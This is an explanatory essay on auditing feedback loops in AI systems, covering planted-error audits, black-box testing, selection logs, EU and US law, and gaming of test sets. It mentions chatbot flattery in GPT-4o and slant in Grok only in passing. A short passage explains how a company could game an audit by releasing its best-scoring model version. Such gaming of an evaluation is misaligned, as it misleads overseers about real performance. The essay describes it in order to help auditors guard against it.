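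These reruns assume that everyone else would have rated the notes the same way, which may not be true. Studying a real rule change avoids that assumption. On 28 February 2022 the platform replaced simple majority voting with this algorithm, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the change with the seven months after. But a before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in those months, including who took part. Neither method shows whether the notes were true, since the ratings record only whether people found them helpful.

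### Planting errors

The auditor can also add known errors and see which ones the loop corrects. Software testers do the same when they insert faults into a program to see how many their colleagues catch.

Suppose an auditor plants 100 errors that favour the owner of a reference work and 100 equally difficult ones that do not. The loop corrects 41 of the first and 78 of the second, a gap of 37 percentage points. The margin of error is

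$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.41\times 0.59}{100}+\frac{0.78\times 0.22}{100}} \approx 0.126$$

or about 13 points, so the true gap probably lies between 24 and 50 points. If the same rates applied in every round, about 21 of the errors that favour the owner would remain after three rounds, but only one of the others. With only 20 errors of each kind, the margin would be about 28 points and the same gap would be much weaker evidence.

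The result depends on the two groups being equally difficult. The auditor can do this by choosing 200 facts and writing two false versions of each, one that favours the owner and one that doesn't. If a company's sales grew by 10%, the versions might give 14% and 6%. The auditor then picks at random which 100 facts get the favourable version, so that obscure facts and hard-to-find sources are spread evenly between the groups.

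One version may still be more believable than the other. The auditor can check this by giving the same errors to people with no stake in the company, who use the same sources and don't know the purpose of the test. If they corrected 60% of the favourable errors and 75% of the others, 15 points of the 37-point gap might arise because the favourable errors are harder to catch. The remaining 22 points would have a margin of error of about 18 points, because the second measurement has its own uncertainty. Discarding the uneven pairs and starting again would be better.

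To protect the public, the auditor should plant the errors in a private copy of the system that search engines and other companies cannot reach. The errors should not concern private individuals or anything dangerous, such as drug doses. The auditor keeps a list of the planted errors. After the test, the company deletes the copy and any model trained on it, then searches its live data for every planted sentence. Only a few people at the company should know about the test, because staff who recognise planted errors could correct them all.

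A private copy has no ordinary readers to complain about errors, so an audit there tests only the company's own filters and reviewers. To test the whole loop, the auditor can submit matched pairs of well-sourced corrections to errors that are already public. On a site like Grokipedia, outsiders could do this without permission, and each accepted correction would improve the encyclopedia. But real errors are harder to match for difficulty than planted ones.

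A loop that corrects 5% of each kind of error is fair but nearly useless, so equal correction rates are not enough. The auditor should also read the corrections, since the system may have replaced one false statement with another. The test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

### What testing from outside misses

In a black-box test, the auditor sends questions to a finished system and studies the answers. Such tests can reveal a slant, as the New York Times's political questions did with Grok, but they seldom show where it came from. If a chatbot never mentions a scandal involving its owner, engineers may have removed the reports before training, a reviewer may have marked down answers that mentioned it, or the system prompt may forbid the subject. The chatbot's answers could be identical in all three cases, but each would need a different remedy.

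Black-box tests also predict poorly what a loop will do next. A model that gives a false answer 10% of the time may be halfway through correcting it or just starting to drift towards it. Testing earlier versions would help to show whether the false answer is becoming more or less common, but companies often withdraw them. With the selection log, auditors could check whether people had been keeping the false answer more often than the true one.

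Lighthouse Reports had the outcomes of individual cases in Sweden, which let it go beyond a black-box test. But the agency refused to disclose the model's code or even its input variables, so Lighthouse Reports could show that the model selected too many women, but not which inputs were responsible. Governments in other countries had given it documentation, source code and even working models. Lighthouse Reports (2023) calls its investigation of a welfare model in Rotterdam an "inside-out audit". The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell called that model's predictions essentially "random guessing".

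### Records that make later audits possible

A selection log records every item that could have entered training, whether or not it did. A useful entry identifies the item and its source, the model version that produced or ranked it, the selection rule applied, and the decision. It also gives the label, who supplied it, and whether the system's own action could have affected the outcome. If selection was partly random, the log should include each item's probability of selection, because an auditor needs it to correct for over-represented cases.

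Some developers already publish some of the data such an audit would need. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on a language model, lists how many web documents each filter removed as the total fell from 252.6 billion to 38.7 billion. Document-length filters alone removed 103.4 billion. These counts show which filters removed the most documents, but not whom those documents favoured.

Keeping every removed document would be costly, but a random sample is often enough. If the Olmo developers kept one in a million of the documents they removed, an auditor would have about 214,000 to examine. Few of those would be about any one company, so a developer should keep a larger share of the documents that mention its owner, competitors or critics.

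The log should also record decisions about the system as a whole. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a template in which developers record who gave feedback, why they asked for it, which changes they considered, which they chose, and what effect each had. Developers also have to justify doing nothing. At OpenAI, such a record would have documented, before the GPT-4o release, that expert testers had raised concerns and why the company went ahead. Three practitioners interviewed for the paper saw benefits for audits, though two thought collecting the information from colleagues could be a nuisance.

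A company can rewrite a log after a problem comes to light, or damage it by accident, as when accepted edits on Grokipedia later appeared as rejected. The company can guard against this by regularly giving an outside body a cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters an entry. The outside body can then detect tampering without seeing the contents.

### What the law requires

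Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, the rule on biased outputs mentioned at the start, also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to take suitable measures against any remaining feedback loops. High-risk uses include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, The National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

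Once the duties apply, the maker of a high-risk system will have to document how it selected, labelled and cleaned its data. A regulator who read a credit model's file could notice that the data include no outcomes for rejected applicants. But the Act does not prescribe any of the five tests or require companies to keep discarded data, and most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. A company might also argue that the rule covers only systems that update themselves in use, not those that engineers retrain and release as new versions. General chatbots and encyclopedias mostly fall outside the high-risk category, so the rule would not normally apply to flattery in ChatGPT or to a rewritten training corpus.

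The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data. The auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties, which include assessing the risks that its algorithms pose to society. An audit could reveal that a platform had never examined whether its appeals process favours large publishers. It would not necessarily reveal how many of the publishers' posts were true, because the Act doesn't require auditors to check individual posts.

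Article 40 lets researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data to study such risks. They could request a random sample of posts that nobody appealed and fact-check them. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data or if disclosure would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers therefore may not be able to study material the platform has deleted. Article 40 also gives them no right to make the platform retrain a model or withhold a model from a random group.

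In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA authorises the plan, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the maker to carry out the planned updates without a new application for each one. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

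Such a plan could show a reviewer that a company intends to retrain a risk score on patients whom doctors treated according to that score. It might not expose the resulting error, because the updated score would match the new records. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues similarly warned that biases caused by updating could go undetected under the FDA's earlier proposals. They advise developers to decide before deploying a score how they will update it, and the FDA could ask for a holdout set at that stage.

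### Independence, secrecy and privacy

An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to report problems. The Digital Services Act bars fees that depend on the audit's result, and it bars auditors who have audited the same company for more than ten years in a row or sold it related services in the previous year. The company still chooses its auditor, but a regulator could remove that influence by assigning auditors and collecting a fixed fee from the companies.

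Judging auditors by whether they agree with the system can also make them less independent. In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring raters by how often their ratings matched a note's final status, and used those scores to decide who could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings from before and after the change. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between a rater's political alignment with a note and the rating they gave it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters who leaned towards the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and controversial subjects attracted relatively fewer notes.

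The researchers interpret the less partisan rating as a sign that people in the minority were anticipating what the majority would say, so it may not be an improvement. They propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, even if those raters regularly disagree with the majority. A company that hires expert testers could likewise keep those who often object to a release.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, since a published fraud model would tell people how to avoid detection. The IRS handled this by showing researchers how it selects returns while limiting what they could publish, and the Treasury Department reviewed the results for confidential information. Readers learned about the racial disparity, although they cannot check the confidential details. The Swedish agency used the same argument to withhold almost everything. When reporters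 asked for figures they knew it had published in its annual reports, it told them the information was confidential. The reporters finally got the 2017 data from the body that supervises the agency.

Privacy rules can make a bias harder to detect. The Swedish data came in five separate versions, one for each characteristic, such as sex or foreign background. Nobody could link them, so the reporters couldn't tell whether women with a foreign background fared worse than other women. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, then used matched records of people's self-reported race to check their assumptions. This is one reason their estimate is a range. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July amendment widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases, which may make such checks easier in Europe.

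### When the audit set becomes a target

A test set stops being an outside check once it influences training, most obviously when test questions end up in the training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) searched samples of four large text collections for 13-word runs from 303,139 test items. For nine of the twelve tests, fewer than 0.3% of items matched in any sample. The other three had more matches, but in the background passages rather than the answers. Such a search requires access to the training text and can miss paraphrased questions.

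A company can also fit its model to a test without seeing any of the questions. Suppose it trains 20 versions that are all 80% accurate, and an auditor tests each one on the same 400 questions. Each score will vary by about two points through chance. If those chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 84% on average, and the company can release that version and report an improvement that doesn't exist. If it keeps building on whichever version scores best, the audit score becomes a correction signal. By the covariance condition, any behaviour that tends to accompany a high score will then spread, whether or not it is related to truth.

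The auditor can limit this by keeping the questions secret, reporting only whether a version passed, and restricting how many versions a company may submit. Drawing a new random sample of cases for each audit is safer, because the company cannot have trained on labels that did not yet exist. It also costs more, since someone independent has to determine the correct label for every new case.
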